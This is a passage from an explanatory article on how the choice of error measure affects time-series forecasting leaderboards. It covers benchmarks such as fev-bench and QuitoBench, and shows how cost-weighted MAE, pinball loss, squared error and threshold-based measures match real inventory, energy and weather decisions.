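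The first eight places are the same under both measures. Over all 32 models, the rank correlation is 0.99, and only 9 of the 496 pairs change order. But the models range from the best pretrained ones to the naive forecast, and no plausible weighting would reverse most of those pairs. The six models in places 9 to 14 are within 1.3 points of each other under MASE, and the rank correlation among them is 0.09. They are about as close as the leaders of M5 were, and their order changes about as easily.

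The agreement is also high because fev-bench calculates WAPE separately for each variable in a task and then averages the results. In 34 of the 100 tasks, each variable has only one series. A cloud computing task with 100 measurements, for instance, has 100 separate WAPEs, so a measurement with large values can't outweigh one with small values. WAPE can favour high-volume series only in the other 66 tasks, and some of those have just two to eight series. The comparison therefore understates how much the choice of measure would matter to a retailer with thousands of products.

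The weighting affects the size of a model's lead even where it doesn't affect the model's rank. TimesFM 3.0 cuts the seasonal naive error by 37.8% under MASE and by 41.7% under WAPE. All 31 other methods also do better relative to the seasonal naive forecast under WAPE, probably because that forecast does comparatively badly on high-volume series. A company deciding whether a new model is worth its price would therefore estimate a different saving under each measure.

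The earlier technical report *Chronos-2* (2025) gives win rates for 15 models on the same benchmark. Under MASE, TiRex came second with 75.1%, ahead of TimesFM 2.5 with 74.4%. Under WAPE, TimesFM 2.5 was ahead of TiRex, 74.1% to 73.7%, and TabPFN-TS rose from eighth place to fifth. The report uses MASE for fev-bench as a whole but switches to WAPE for 17 retail tasks, calling it "domain-appropriate". The Amazon team thus chooses weights by purpose, with equal weights for a general ranking and volume weights for retail.

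In September 2026, the pretrained model t0-beta ranked third on GIFT-Eval by both MASE and CRPS, behind the same two models. GIFT-Eval's MASE scores a point forecast and weights series equally, while its CRPS scores the whole distribution and weights series by volume. The agreement suggests that neither difference matters much near the top of that leaderboard.

### Large errors and the right target

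Xue and colleagues at Ant Group built QuitoBench from the traffic of application services at Alipay, the payment platform. They chose 1,290 series to cover evenly the eight combinations of strong or weak trend, seasonality and regularity. Ten models forecast each series in 18 settings, which combine three lengths of history, three horizons, and forecasting the five kinds of traffic in each series together or separately. Xue and colleagues rank the models by MAE within each series and setting, then average the ranks so that each series counts equally and no outlier dominates.

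They then repeated the ranking with mean squared error (MSE). Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair, was 0.723 over the individual cases, so about one pair of models in seven changed order. The same model came first under both measures in 54.4% of cases. In the overall ranking, Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth, while CrossFormer, a much smaller neural network trained on Alipay data, stayed first. Both rankings weight series equally, so the comparison shows the effect of penalising large errors more heavily but doesn't test how to weight series.

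Kolassa's 2020 article *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* explains why such reversals happen. A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one number, and different error measures can favor different numbers. If sales will be 10, 10, 10 or 50 with equal probability, a forecast of 10 minimizes the expected absolute error, while a forecast of 20 minimizes the expected squared error.

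| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 10 | 400 |
| 20 (the mean) | 15 | 300 |

If two forecasters both know these probabilities exactly, but one reports the median and the other the mean, the two measures will rank them differently. So when a leaderboard scores a single set of point forecasts from each model by several measures, its rankings depend partly on whether each model submitted medians or means.

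Kolassa's explanation would account for much of the QuitoBench result. Xue and colleagues trained the five smaller neural networks to minimise squared error, which pulls their forecasts towards the mean. The three pretrained models produce quantiles, and their usual point forecast is the median. Under MSE, all three pretrained models dropped two or three places, and three of the five smaller networks rose by two or three. Xue and colleagues attribute the shifts to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors, which is compatible with Kolassa's explanation.

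QuitoBench also reports average MAE next to the average ranks, although Xue and colleagues don't present this as a comparison of weightings. Averaging MAE directly gives more weight to cases with large errors, and Chronos-2 again drops from second to fifth, behind PatchTST, iTransformer and TSMixer. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.72, about the same as between the MAE and MSE rankings (0.73).

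The length of the history explains part of the drop. With 96 past values, the pretrained models had an average MAE of 0.455 and the smaller networks 0.343. With 576 or more, the pretrained models were ahead by 0.250 to 0.296. Their errors with short histories are large enough to decide which group has the lower average error, but a ranking counts each such case the same as any other. The direct average is of little use to a company with years of hourly data, because it includes short histories that the company doesn't have.

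### Reading a place on a leaderboard

Hyndman, who proposed MASE with Koehler, advises against choosing a model from a leaderboard. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026), a set of answers to a journalist's questions, he recommends that organisations test models on their own data with a moving forecast origin. An aggregate score can hide large differences on the kind of series a business needs to forecast. A model that leads on MASE by a small margin can be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run.

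Results by domain support his view. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, the first version of TimesFM had the best average rank of any model on the four sales configurations, 2.75, but an average rank of 13.9 on the 20 configurations from web and cloud operations. On the sales data, TimesFM was best by average rank, TFT by CRPS and a version of Salesforce's Moirai by MAPE. These models are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily do equally well in every domain either.

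Hyndman also warns that public test data have leaked into training data. He cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, which found that only 6% of the 401 data sets used across 22 published pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data. Even data that a model was not trained on can be correlated with its training data, for example because both contain the COVID shock.

fev-bench relies on developers to declare such overlap. Where they do, it replaces the model's score on the affected task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai 2.0 has 28 such tasks out of 100, so its place reflects partly the accuracy of another model.

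He also worries that the statistical baselines are weak. Shchur and colleagues gave their classical methods at most the last 1,000 values of each series, and when a method ran for more than six hours, they used the seasonal naive score instead. This happened on four tasks for their combination of classical methods. The substitution can explain little of the gap between that combination's skill score of 16% under MASE and Chronos-2's 36%. Still, a buyer who already runs well-tuned classical models should expect a smaller gain than the leaderboard shows.

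A buyer whose costs lie mostly in a few series can still use the leaderboard to rule out weak candidates. The top eight models on fev-bench cut the seasonal naive error by 33% to 41% under MASE and by 37% to 45% under WAPE, so their advantage over simple methods doesn't depend on the choice between these two weightings. Shortlisting these models is reasonable if the buyer's data resemble some of the benchmark's tasks.

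A small lead on a benchmark is weak evidence about which model will suit a particular buyer. *TiRex-2* (2026) compares the new TiRex model with Chronos-2 on fev-bench. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 35.5% under MASE and TiRex-2 has 33.7%, so Chronos-2's errors are about 2.7% smaller. Chronos-2 has the lower error on 56% of the tasks, and the 95% interval for TiRex-2's share is 34% to 54%. For a buyer with one costly series, the higher-placed model is thus only a little more likely than the other to be the better choice. TiRex-2 tends to do better where only the past values of other variables, such as weather, are known, and Chronos-2 where future values, such as planned promotions, are known too. Which of these cases applies to the costly series is a better guide than the difference in rank.

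The best model overall is seldom the best on every task. In an extended version of the *Chronos-2* technical report, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) measure each model's average gap to the best model on each task. Under MASE, the gap was 4.5% for Chronos-2 and 10.5% for the next model. This average helps a buyer who must choose one model for many unknown tasks, but a buyer with one important task needs to know the gap on that task.

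When most of the costs come from a few series, the higher-ranked of two close models can also be the more expensive one. Suppose five series out of thousands account for 60% of a buyer's costs from forecast errors. If one model's errors are 5% smaller than another's on those five and 3% larger on all the others, it costs the buyer about 1.8% less but ranks lower because its MASE is higher.

Retailers have more reasons to be cautious about these rankings. Sales make up only 4 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, and few of its series include information about promotions or prices. In fev-bench, 20 of the 100 tasks are retail, but the seven with the most series, including all three M5 tasks, have a single test window, and the M5 results showed how much the order of close models can change from one window to the next. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with variables that change over time, such as prices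 or weather, Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with those variables and 40.9% without them, under the scaled quantile loss. Switching from MASE to WAPE changed the gap between any two of the first 14 models' skill scores on fev-bench by at most about two points. A retailer should therefore check whether a model uses its promotion plans before considering how the leaderboard weights the series.

Shchur and colleagues publish the results for every task, so a grocer can select the tasks that resemble its own business and rank the models again on only those. But each task's published score is already an average over series, so the grocer has to run the shortlisted models on its own sales data to give more weight to the products where errors cost most.

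## Which measure fits which kind of cost?

Before a grocer tests the shortlisted models on its own sales, it has to establish its unit costs and the shape of its cost function. Unit costs determine how much each product's errors count. The shape, meaning how fast the loss grows with the size of the error and whether a surplus costs as much as a shortage, determines which errors within a product count most and which number a method should forecast.

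| How errors turn into costs | Measure that adds up to the cost | Cheapest forecast to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of error costs c_i in either direction | c_i × MAE_i, summed over the series | Median |
| Each unit short costs b_i, each unit left over costs h_i | (b_i + h_i) × pinball loss at the level b_i/(b_i + h_i), summed | Quantile at that level |
| The cost is g_i times the square of the error | g_i × mean squared error, summed | Mean |
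| All series draw on one pool of stock or capacity | One of the measures above, applied to the error of the total | Median, quantile or mean of the total |
| A cost arises only if the forecast leads to the wrong side of a threshold | The cost of the decisions themselves | Probability of crossing the threshold |

### Linear costs and the median

A cleaning company plans staff hours for an office block and a hospital. Each hour too many wastes an hour's wages, and each hour too few means hiring a temp at double pay, so an hour's error in either direction costs one extra hourly wage. The wage is €20 at the office and €35 for the trained staff at the hospital. Method D misses by 3 hours a day at the office and 1 at the hospital, and method E by 1.5 and 2. E has the lower MAE, 1.75 against 2, but its errors cost €100 a day, while D's cost €95. The cost-weighted MAE gives these sums directly. A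 company that prefers scaled errors can get the same ranking by weighting each relative error by c_i × Q_i, as derived earlier.

With costs of this shape, the best forecast is the median. If the outcome is more likely to lie above the forecast than below it, raising the forecast by one unit reduces the error more often than it increases it. Raising it further stops helping at the median, where the two chances are equal. Fixed weights don't move that point, so the median is also the best forecast under MASE.

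Gneiting (2009) showed how misleading this can be in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. He simulated a very volatile asset value over 100,000 days and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean for each day, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always 0.05.

| | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
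|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Mean squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, has the lowest mean absolute error. The statistician does worse because he reports the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error and is only 0.455 times the mean in this simulation. When a forecaster with the same knowledge reports the median, the mean absolute error falls to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either name the error measure beforehand or say which number they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Kolassa makes the same argument in his 2020 article on the "best" point forecast.

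Forecasters often break this rule without noticing, because a model is trained to minimise its own error measure. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods by MAE when only the new method was trained on absolute errors and the others were trained on squared errors. Those other methods were forecasting the mean, so part of the new method's lead comes from the choice of measure.

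### When the best forecast is zero

For series that are mostly zero, such as the sales of slow sellers, MAE and MASE favour a forecast of zero. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) encountered this in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* with daily rainfall from American weather stations, where about 73% of the days were dry. In each test, a model forecast the next 64 days from 512 days of history.

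An all-zero forecast had a mean MASE of 0.6398, and so did the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos, a predecessor of Chronos-2. The smallest version, with 20 million parameters, had exactly the same MASE as each larger version, up to 709 million parameters, on 97.3% to 99.2% of the tests. Every version's median forecast was zero on most days, so the score depended almost entirely on how much rain fell.

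A forecast needs no skill here to reach a MASE of 0.64, even though that is 36% below the naive forecast's past error. Averaging pinball loss over nine quantile levels didn't help much either. The average differed between the versions only in the third decimal place, and its median over the tests equaled the score of an all-zero forecast. Yang and colleagues advise checking that a metric changes when the model does. An equally easy check is to include an all-zero forecast among the methods compared.

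The zero forecast is sometimes right, though. Suppose a product sells one unit on three days in ten and none on the others. Stocking none gives an MAE of 0.3, and stocking one gives 0.7. If a leftover unit costs as much as a missed sale, the shop should stock none. But if a leftover costs 10 cents to store overnight and a missed sale loses €2 of profit, stocking none costs 60 cents a day on average and stocking one costs 7 cents. Choosing by MAE would still lead the shop to stock none, at more than eight times the cost, because MAE weights both mistakes equally.

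### Shortages and leftovers

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Operations researchers call any decision of this kind a *newsvendor problem*. Each unit left over costs h, the overage cost, and each unit of unmet demand costs b, the underage cost. On a single day,

cost = b × units short + h × units left over

*Pinball loss* at the level τ, a number between 0 and 1, charges τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls below. To turn the cost into a pinball loss, take the factor b + h out of both terms:

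cost = (b + h) × [ b/(b + h) × units short + h/(b + h) × units left over ]

The two fractions in the brackets add up to 1. With τ = b/(b + h), the second fraction is 1 − τ, and the brackets contain the pinball loss at level τ. So, for an order equal to the forecast,

cost = (b + h) × pinball loss at the level b/(b + h)

and the cost of all series together is the sum of (b_i + h_i) times each series' mean pinball loss at its own level. If b and h are both equal to c, the level is 0.5 and the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the formula gives c × MAE, the linear case again.

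The same level determines how much the seller should order. One more unit saves b if demand turns out higher than the current order and costs h if it doesn't. The extra unit therefore lowers the expected cost as long as the probability that demand stays within the current order is below b/(b + h). The order with the lowest expected cost is the quantile of demand at that level, which *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) calls the critical quantile. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, describes the level as reflecting the different costs of forecasting too low and too high.

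The shopkeeper's milk costs 70 cents per spoiled carton (h) and 30 cents per missed sale (b), so the level is 0.3. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 cartons, ordering the median of 100 costs €5.00 a day on average, and ordering the 30% quantile of 92 costs €4.20. MAE would favour the forecast of 100. Ordering slightly too much or too little adds little cost, though, so a shopkeeper who gets b and h a little wrong loses little. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives the extra cost as (b + h) times the gap between the probability that demand is at or below the order and the ideal 0.3, added up from the best order to the chosen one. Ordering 96 cartons costs only 20 cents a day more than ordering 92, because the gap is still narrow there.

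For the slow seller with the 10-cent storage cost, the quantile level is 2/2.10, or 95%. The quantile at level τ is zero whenever the probability of zero sales is at least τ. This product has no sales on 70% of days, so every level up to 70% gives an order of zero, while the 95% level gives an order of one unit. A measure can distinguish between forecasts for such products only if it uses quantile levels above their usual share of zeros.

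With several products, the factor b + h matters as much as the level. Suppose a pharmacy also sells sandwiches. A missing sandwich costs €3 and a leftover one €2. A missing dose of a short-lived medicine costs €45 and a leftover one €5.

| Average per day | Method J | Method K |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches short | 2 | 3 |
| Sandwiches left over | 1 | 2 |
| Doses short | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Doses left over | 1 | 1.5 |
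| Pinball loss, sandwiches (60% level) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Pinball loss, medicine (90% level) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sum of the two pinball losses | 2.06 | 2.84 |
| Cost (weights of 5 and 50) | €31 | €25 |

J has smaller errors on both products and a smaller sum of pinball losses, but K costs less because the medicine seldom runs out with K. A published average of pinball losses over many series that uses the same levels for every series can therefore rank the more expensive method first, just as MASE can.

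Pinball loss has to score the quantity the company orders. Many companies forecast the mean and add a safety stock, so the formula should use the sum of the two. The formula also assumes that each day is independent of the others. If today's leftover stock reduces tomorrow's order, or deliveries take a week, only a simulation of the stock gives the exact cost.

### Costs that grow with the square of the error

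When demand for electricity exceeds the forecast, the operator uses the cheapest spare plant first, then more expensive ones. If each additional megawatt-hour costs €2 more than the last, a miss of e megawatt-hours costs about e² euros. Over four hours, method S misses by 5 megawatt-hours each time, and method T misses by 1, 1, 1 and 13. T has the lower MAE, 4 against 5, but its misses cost €172, compared with €100 for S.

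If the cost of an error in series i is g_i times the error squared, the matching measure is the sum across series of g_i times the mean squared error. The best forecast under this measure is the mean of the outcome, because the expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The forecast affects only the distance, which is zero when the forecast equals the mean.

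The scaled measure RMSSE takes a square root for each series before averaging, which undoes part of the penalty for large errors. Suppose two series have equal stakes, and S has an RMSSE of 1.0 on both while T has 0.3 on one and 1.6 on the other. T has the lower average, 0.95, but its squares add up to 2.65 and those of S to 2, so T costs about a third more. To follow cost, a company has to average the squares and weight each one by g_i times the series' past mean squared naive error. The M5 competition's measure averages the roots, so it wouldn't match squared costs even with perfect weights.

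Some costs have one shape for shortages and another for surpluses. If a hospital runs out of a drug on the day a patient needs it, the whole course of treatment may fail, and the loss grows faster than the number of missing doses, while each leftover dose adds about the same cost. None of the formulas fits this case exactly, but the hospital can write the cost as a function of the forecast error, apply it to every day of the test period and add up the results.

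### One pool of capacity

The formulas so far calculate the cost of each series separately and add up the results. This is wrong if the series share stock or capacity, because a surplus in one can then cover a shortage in another.

A warehouse supplies two shops each morning. Method U forecasts 10 units too many for one shop and 10 too few for the other, while method V forecasts 4 too many for both. The MAE is 10 for U and 4 for V, and V is the better method if each shop keeps its own stock. If the warehouse ships whatever each shop needs from common stock, U's errors cancel and cost nothing, while V leaves the warehouse with 8 units too many. The measure that matches this cost is the error of the total, or the pinball loss of the total if shortages and leftovers cost different amounts. The inventory section of *Improved Semi-Parametric Bounds for Tail Probability and Expected Loss* (2024)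 treats a central warehouse this way, so that choosing its stock is the same as choosing a forecast evaluated with a piecewise linear score.

Adding up the forecasts for the shops doesn't always give the right forecast for the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through an example of two products with identical, independent and skewed demand, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678.

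| | Sum over the two products | Forecast for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| 95% quantile | 9.49 | 7.75 |

The last row follows from the same demand distribution. Means add up, but medians and 95% quantiles don't. A company that sets its common stock by adding up its shops' 95% quantiles holds 22% more than it needs to meet demand on 95% of days. The gap depends on how demand is correlated. If demand for the two products has a correlation of about 0.78, the median of the total drops from 3.672 to 3.420, close to the sum of the medians.

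Electricity grid operators pool forecast errors on a large scale. They keep *reserves*, power plants or other sources ready to step in when supply and demand differ. The review *Wind Energy* (2013) defines what reserves must cover as the sum of errors in forecasting demand, losses from plant failures, and errors in forecasting wind and other variable sources. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) merges the errors for demand, wind and solar power into one distribution of the net error. It treats the three errors as independent, which it found reasonable in data from New York's grid operator.

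Pooling changes the weights as well as the measure. Suppose the errors in forecasting solar power, demand and wind power are independent, with standard deviations of 300, 400 and 500 megawatts. The standard deviation of the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 707 megawatts rather than 1,200. Cutting the solar figure by 100 megawatts lowers the total by 36, while cutting the wind figure by 100 lowers it by 67. Reducing error by a megawatt therefore lowers the total more in a series where errors are already large. MAE gives a megawatt of error the same weight in both series, and MASE will usually give it less weight in the wind series, so equal weighting of series is least suitable when they share one pool.

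The errors cancel only if they are not all in the same direction and if capacity can reach the place that needs it. *Dynamic Reserve and Transmission Capacity Allocation in Wind-Dominated Power Systems* (2020) sets the reserve from a quantile of the combined forecast for all wind farms, and the operator's risk aversion determines the quantile. The correlations between sites are based on Danish records. The method also lets the operator set aside room on the lines between zones to carry reserves. In German data for 2010 to 2013, *Grid Integration Costs of Fluctuating Renewable Energy Sources* (2014) found that the forecast error was smaller relative to capacity where more wind and solar capacity was combined.

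Many companies face both kinds of cost. Their shops run out of single products during the day, and their warehouse runs short when total demand over the week exceeds its stock. The measure is then the sum of the shops' pinball losses, calculated with the shops' costs, and the warehouse's pinball losses, calculated with its own. These costs also determine how much each level of a hierarchy such as M5's should count.

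### Costs that arise at thresholds

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a fruit grower should cover the trees for the night. Covering them costs €200, and a frost on bare trees destroys fruit worth €2,000. On four nights the temperature falls to −1, 2, 9 and 14 degrees. Weather service W forecasts 1, 2, 9 and 14, and weather service Z forecasts −2, 4, 6 and 18. The MAE is 0.5 degrees for W and 2.5 for Z. A grower who covers the trees whenever the forecast is zero or below loses €2,000 with W and spends €200 with Z.

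Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss model*. Protection costs C, and going without it when the event occurs costs L. If the forecast gives a probability of frost instead of a single temperature, the grower should protect the trees whenever that probability is above C/L, here 10%. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather model that produces many possible futures, notes that this ratio is all one needs to know about a user. Because users differ, it reports results for a range of ratios, focusing on low ones, roughly 0.01 to 0.2, for severe weather.

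The usual score is the *relative economic value*:

value = (cost of the best fixed habit − cost with the forecast) / (cost of the best fixed habit − cost with a perfect forecast)

*MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses this measure for warnings of heavy rain up to six hours ahead. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the best fixed habit scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Over the four nights, always covering would cost €800 and never covering would cost €2,000, so always covering is the best habit. Acting on a perfect forecast would cost €200. Z scores 1, and W scores −2 despite its small errors.

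Quantile forecasts can drive the same decisions. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, who should act on rain whenever the 90% quantile of the rainfall forecast is above zero. A forecast of 1 degree on a night that reaches −1 misleads only the growers whose plants die between those temperatures. If we add up the mistakes of growers at every possible threshold, the total is proportional to the size of the miss, with one rate for forecasts that are too high and another for those that are too low. This total is the pinball loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves that every score under which a given quantile is the best forecast is a mixture of such threshold decisions. Pinball loss gives every threshold the same weight.

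A company that knows its threshold should therefore score forecasts only at that threshold. One that doesn't can draw a Murphy diagram, as Ehm and colleagues call it, which plots each method's average cost against the threshold. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method is better under every score of this kind. If the curves cross, the company only needs to know which side of the crossing its threshold is on.

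Which of two good forecasts costs less to act on can depend on the threshold for acting. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared 2021 ensemble forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF with those from a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen. The two were about equal on standard scores for temperature. For decisions about frost protection 15 days ahead, acting on the machine-learning model cost up to 15% less for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% more for sensitive ones. The costs were nearly the same for deciding how much wind power to sell in advance, which depends on the whole range of outcomes. Raeth and Ludwig made up plausible cost functions because they couldn't find published ones, so the percentages illustrate how the result depends on the threshold and don't measure any real grower's savings.

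Deliveries in full packs, like the dairy's crates of ten, are common and also create thresholds. Kolassa reports that of 929 products at a European retailer, only 168 came singly, while 381 came in cartons of 12. A retailer like this one should score the order after rounding to full packs, which will remove much of the difference in MAE between two methods.

### Does it matter in practice?

*Forecasting and loss functions*, an older article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, argues that matching the measure to the cost is impractical, because one forecast serves many purposes, and that there is little evidence it would change which method does best. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* tested this on a large collection of series and found only small discrepancies between the common measures when it ranked methods by their average rank.

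That result fits the M5 data, where switching between absolute and squared errors changed the rankings little. But average ranks count every series equally, and no common measure accounts for the medicine costing more to run out of than the sandwiches, or for two shops sharing a warehouse. At the cleaning company, differences in unit cost alone changed the choice, and cost-weighted MAE handles those. The other examples with costs involved at least one of four features: unequal costs for shortage and surplus, costs that grow with the square of the error, pooled capacity or a threshold. A company with none of these needs only cost-weighted MAE. The objection about many purposes is a good reason to forecast several quantiles instead of one number, so that each department can use the one that suits its costs.

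### Building a measure

1. **Name the decision.** Write down who acts on the forecast, when, and on which quantity. "The shop orders milk every evening for the next day" fixes the level (one product in one shop), the horizon (one day) and the shape of the cost (leftovers and shortages). "The head office books lorries for next week" fixes a different level, a longer horizon and a shared pool.

2. **Estimate the unit costs from past records.** The overage cost h is the easier one, since the shop can divide last year's write-offs by the number of cartons it threw away. For b it has to judge what a customer does when the milk is gone. If four in ten buy another carton with the same margin, a missing carton costs 18 cents and not 30. If customers leave and buy all their groceries elsewhere, it may cost €3. Sales records say little about this, because they stop at the stock on the shelf and hide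 how many people went without. Where both kinds of mistake cost about the same, a single c_i is enough.

3. **Fix the weights before testing.** The company should calculate them from data that end before the test period and write them down before it sees any results, or it may end up with the weights that favour the method it already likes. Australia's heatwave warnings are an example of weights set in advance. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) counts mistakes about whether to issue a severe warning twice as heavily as mistakes about upgrading it to an extreme one, and compares the service with one that never warns at all.

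Gneiting proved that weights that depend on the outcome change which forecast is best. If a product sells 2 units on 60% of days and 10 on the rest, the best forecast under absolute error is the median, 2. If the shop multiplies each day's error by that day's sales, the best forecast becomes 10.

4. **Compute the cost for each method over several test periods.** Moving the forecast origin forward week by week gives many separate results. Each method should supply the quantile, mean or probability that the cost calls for, and a trivial method such as all zeros or last week's figures should run alongside.

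5. **Vary the costs over their plausible range.** In the three-day example, method X left 9 cartons over and fell 6 short, and method Y left 20 over and fell 4 short. X costs 9h + 6b and Y costs 20h + 4b, so Y is cheaper only if b is more than 5.5 times h. With h at 70 cents, a missing carton would have to cost more than €3.85. Both estimates of b, 18 cents and €3, are below that, so the shopkeeper can choose X for these orders without knowing which one is right. If the methods supply quantiles, the level has to move along with b, from 20% at 18 cents to 81% at €3, and the shopkeeper has to compare the methods again at each level.

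6. **Put an interval on the difference.** Suppose one method saves €120 a week on average over 20 test weeks, and the weekly saving has a standard deviation of €400. The standard error is 400/√20, or €89, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of €67 to a saving of €307. At that rate it takes about 45 weeks before the interval excludes zero.

The calculation has to treat errors that occur together as one piece of evidence. In the rainfall study, Yang and colleagues computed their intervals by drawing weather stations at random thousands of times. They then repeated this with whole map squares of two degrees by two, because neighbouring gauges record the same storms, and the intervals became wider. For a retailer, the natural unit to draw is a whole week across all shops, since a heatwave or a holiday affects every shop at once. When a few series account for most of the money, the effective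 number of series is small, and only more weeks will narrow the interval.

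## Do forecasts with lower measured error lead to lower costs in practice?

Researchers can test this by using each forecasting method to place a series of orders against real or simulated demand, then adding up the cost of leftover stock and shortages. Several teams have done so, mostly for stock in shops and warehouses, and a few have run similar tests for weather decisions and battery trading. The methods with the largest errors usually lead to high costs, but among the more accurate methods, the one with the lowest error often doesn't lead to the lowest cost.

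### Too much or too little

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven methods to forecast each product's sales for the next day, using M5 data from one food department in Walmart's Californian shops. In their simulation, the shop orders exactly the forecast amount, a leftover unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 2, 5 or 10. The table shows five of the methods. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the sales history day by day and carries a memory forward, and the temporal CNN is a neural network that slides filters along the history.

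| | MAE | Cost if a missing unit costs 2 | Cost if it costs 5 | Cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.243 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.293 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| Holt-Winters | 1.487 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |
| Naive forecast | 1.505 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

The LSTM has the lowest MAE but gives the lowest cost only in the first cost column. Marik and colleagues call the ranking stable because the two neural networks stay ahead of the other five methods throughout, but the order of those two networks changes.

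The reported figures show why, because they let us separate the LSTM's excess from its shortage. The cost is the average excess plus the average shortage multiplied by the price of a missing unit. Raising that price by 3, from 2 to 5, raises the LSTM's cost by 1.846, so its average shortage is a third of that, 0.615 units a day. The rest of the cost is its average excess, 0.627 units a day.

| Units per product and day | Excess | Shortage | Sum (MAE) | Excess minus shortage |
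|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.627 | 0.615 | 1.243 | 0.01 |
| Temporal CNN | 0.697 | 0.595 | 1.293 | 0.10 |

Using the CNN's forecasts results in 0.070 more leftover units than using the LSTM's, but 0.020 fewer missing units. The CNN is therefore cheaper only if a missing unit costs more than 3.5 times as much as a leftover one.

The last column shows the average amount by which the forecasts exceed sales. The products sell about 1.62 units a day on average, so the CNN's forecasts are about 6% too high. That helps a shop that orders exactly the forecast when shortages are expensive. The boosted trees have the same MAE as the CNN but hardly any upward bias, and ordering from their forecasts costs 5% more when a missing unit costs 5.

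A sensible shop would not order this way. If a missing unit costs five times as much as a leftover, the newsvendor formula calls for the 83% quantile of demand, far above either network's forecast. If both networks forecast that quantile, the CNN's accidental bias would no longer be an advantage, and the published figures don't show which network would then cost less. Marik and colleagues name quantile forecasts as the next step. Their result shows that choosing by MAE can lead to the wrong method when shortages and leftovers cost different amounts, but part of the CNN's lead comes from the ordering rule.

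### When orders come from quantiles

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, also used the M5 data, but with quantile forecasts. They simulated an *order-up-to policy*, under which a shop reviews its stock at fixed intervals and orders enough to bring the total on hand and on order up to a target level. They counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales for several versions of the policy and several kinds of demand.

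Forecast accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was about equal to or higher than the cost of losing a sale. When lost sales cost more than holding stock, as is common in retail, the most accurate method was sometimes not the best choice. This happened especially when the shop reviewed its stock often, when deliveries came quickly, and when products sold intermittently.

Much of this is probably because shops stock whole units. Suppose a product sells an average of 0.3 units a day, with Poisson demand, and the shop wants to meet all demand on at least 95% of days. It should stock one unit, and it would stock the same if it estimated the average at 0.06 or 0.35. A forecast that is a fifth of the true average can therefore lead to the same order as an exact one. For a product that sells 100 a day, an estimate only 10% too low cuts the order from 117 to 106. Rounding matters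 less when the shop orders less often. Over four weeks the slow product sells an average of 8.4 units, and an estimate a third as high leads to a much smaller order.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, found that more accurate forecasts led to lower costs in some cases but not in others. They applied four methods to 28,903 of the M5 series and to 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force. Each method forecast the whole distribution of demand, and the simulation set stock at the quantile that matched the costs. A leftover unit cost 1 and a missing unit cost 4, 9 or 19. They measured accuracy with the *discrete ranked probability score* (DRPS), the version of CRPS for whole numbers, where lower is better.

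On the M5 series, the Poisson model was the most accurate of the four and also the cheapest at all three cost ratios. On the spare parts the picture was different:

| Spare parts | DRPS | Cost at ratio 4 | Cost at ratio 9 | Cost at ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling of gaps between demands | 1.762 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 161.3 |
| Negative binomial | 1.797 | 31.5 | 70.9 | 136.8 |
| Resampling of whether demand occurs | 1.810 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 137.6 |
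| Poisson | 2.042 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 135.1 |

The most accurate method had the highest costs at the two higher ratios, and the least accurate had the lowest costs at a ratio of 19. DRPS gives equal weight to every possible level of demand, but a stockkeeper with a ratio of 19 uses only the 95% quantile. A method can predict the many months without demand very well and still misestimate that quantile.

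At a ratio of 4, the cheapest method had 0.2 units left over for every 7.6 units it was short, so it saved money by stocking almost nothing. That is the right choice if an air force would rather ground an aircraft than keep the part. But Wang and colleagues had no cost data for the parts, so they assumed the same ratio of 4 as in the retail experiment.

### Spare parts for lorries

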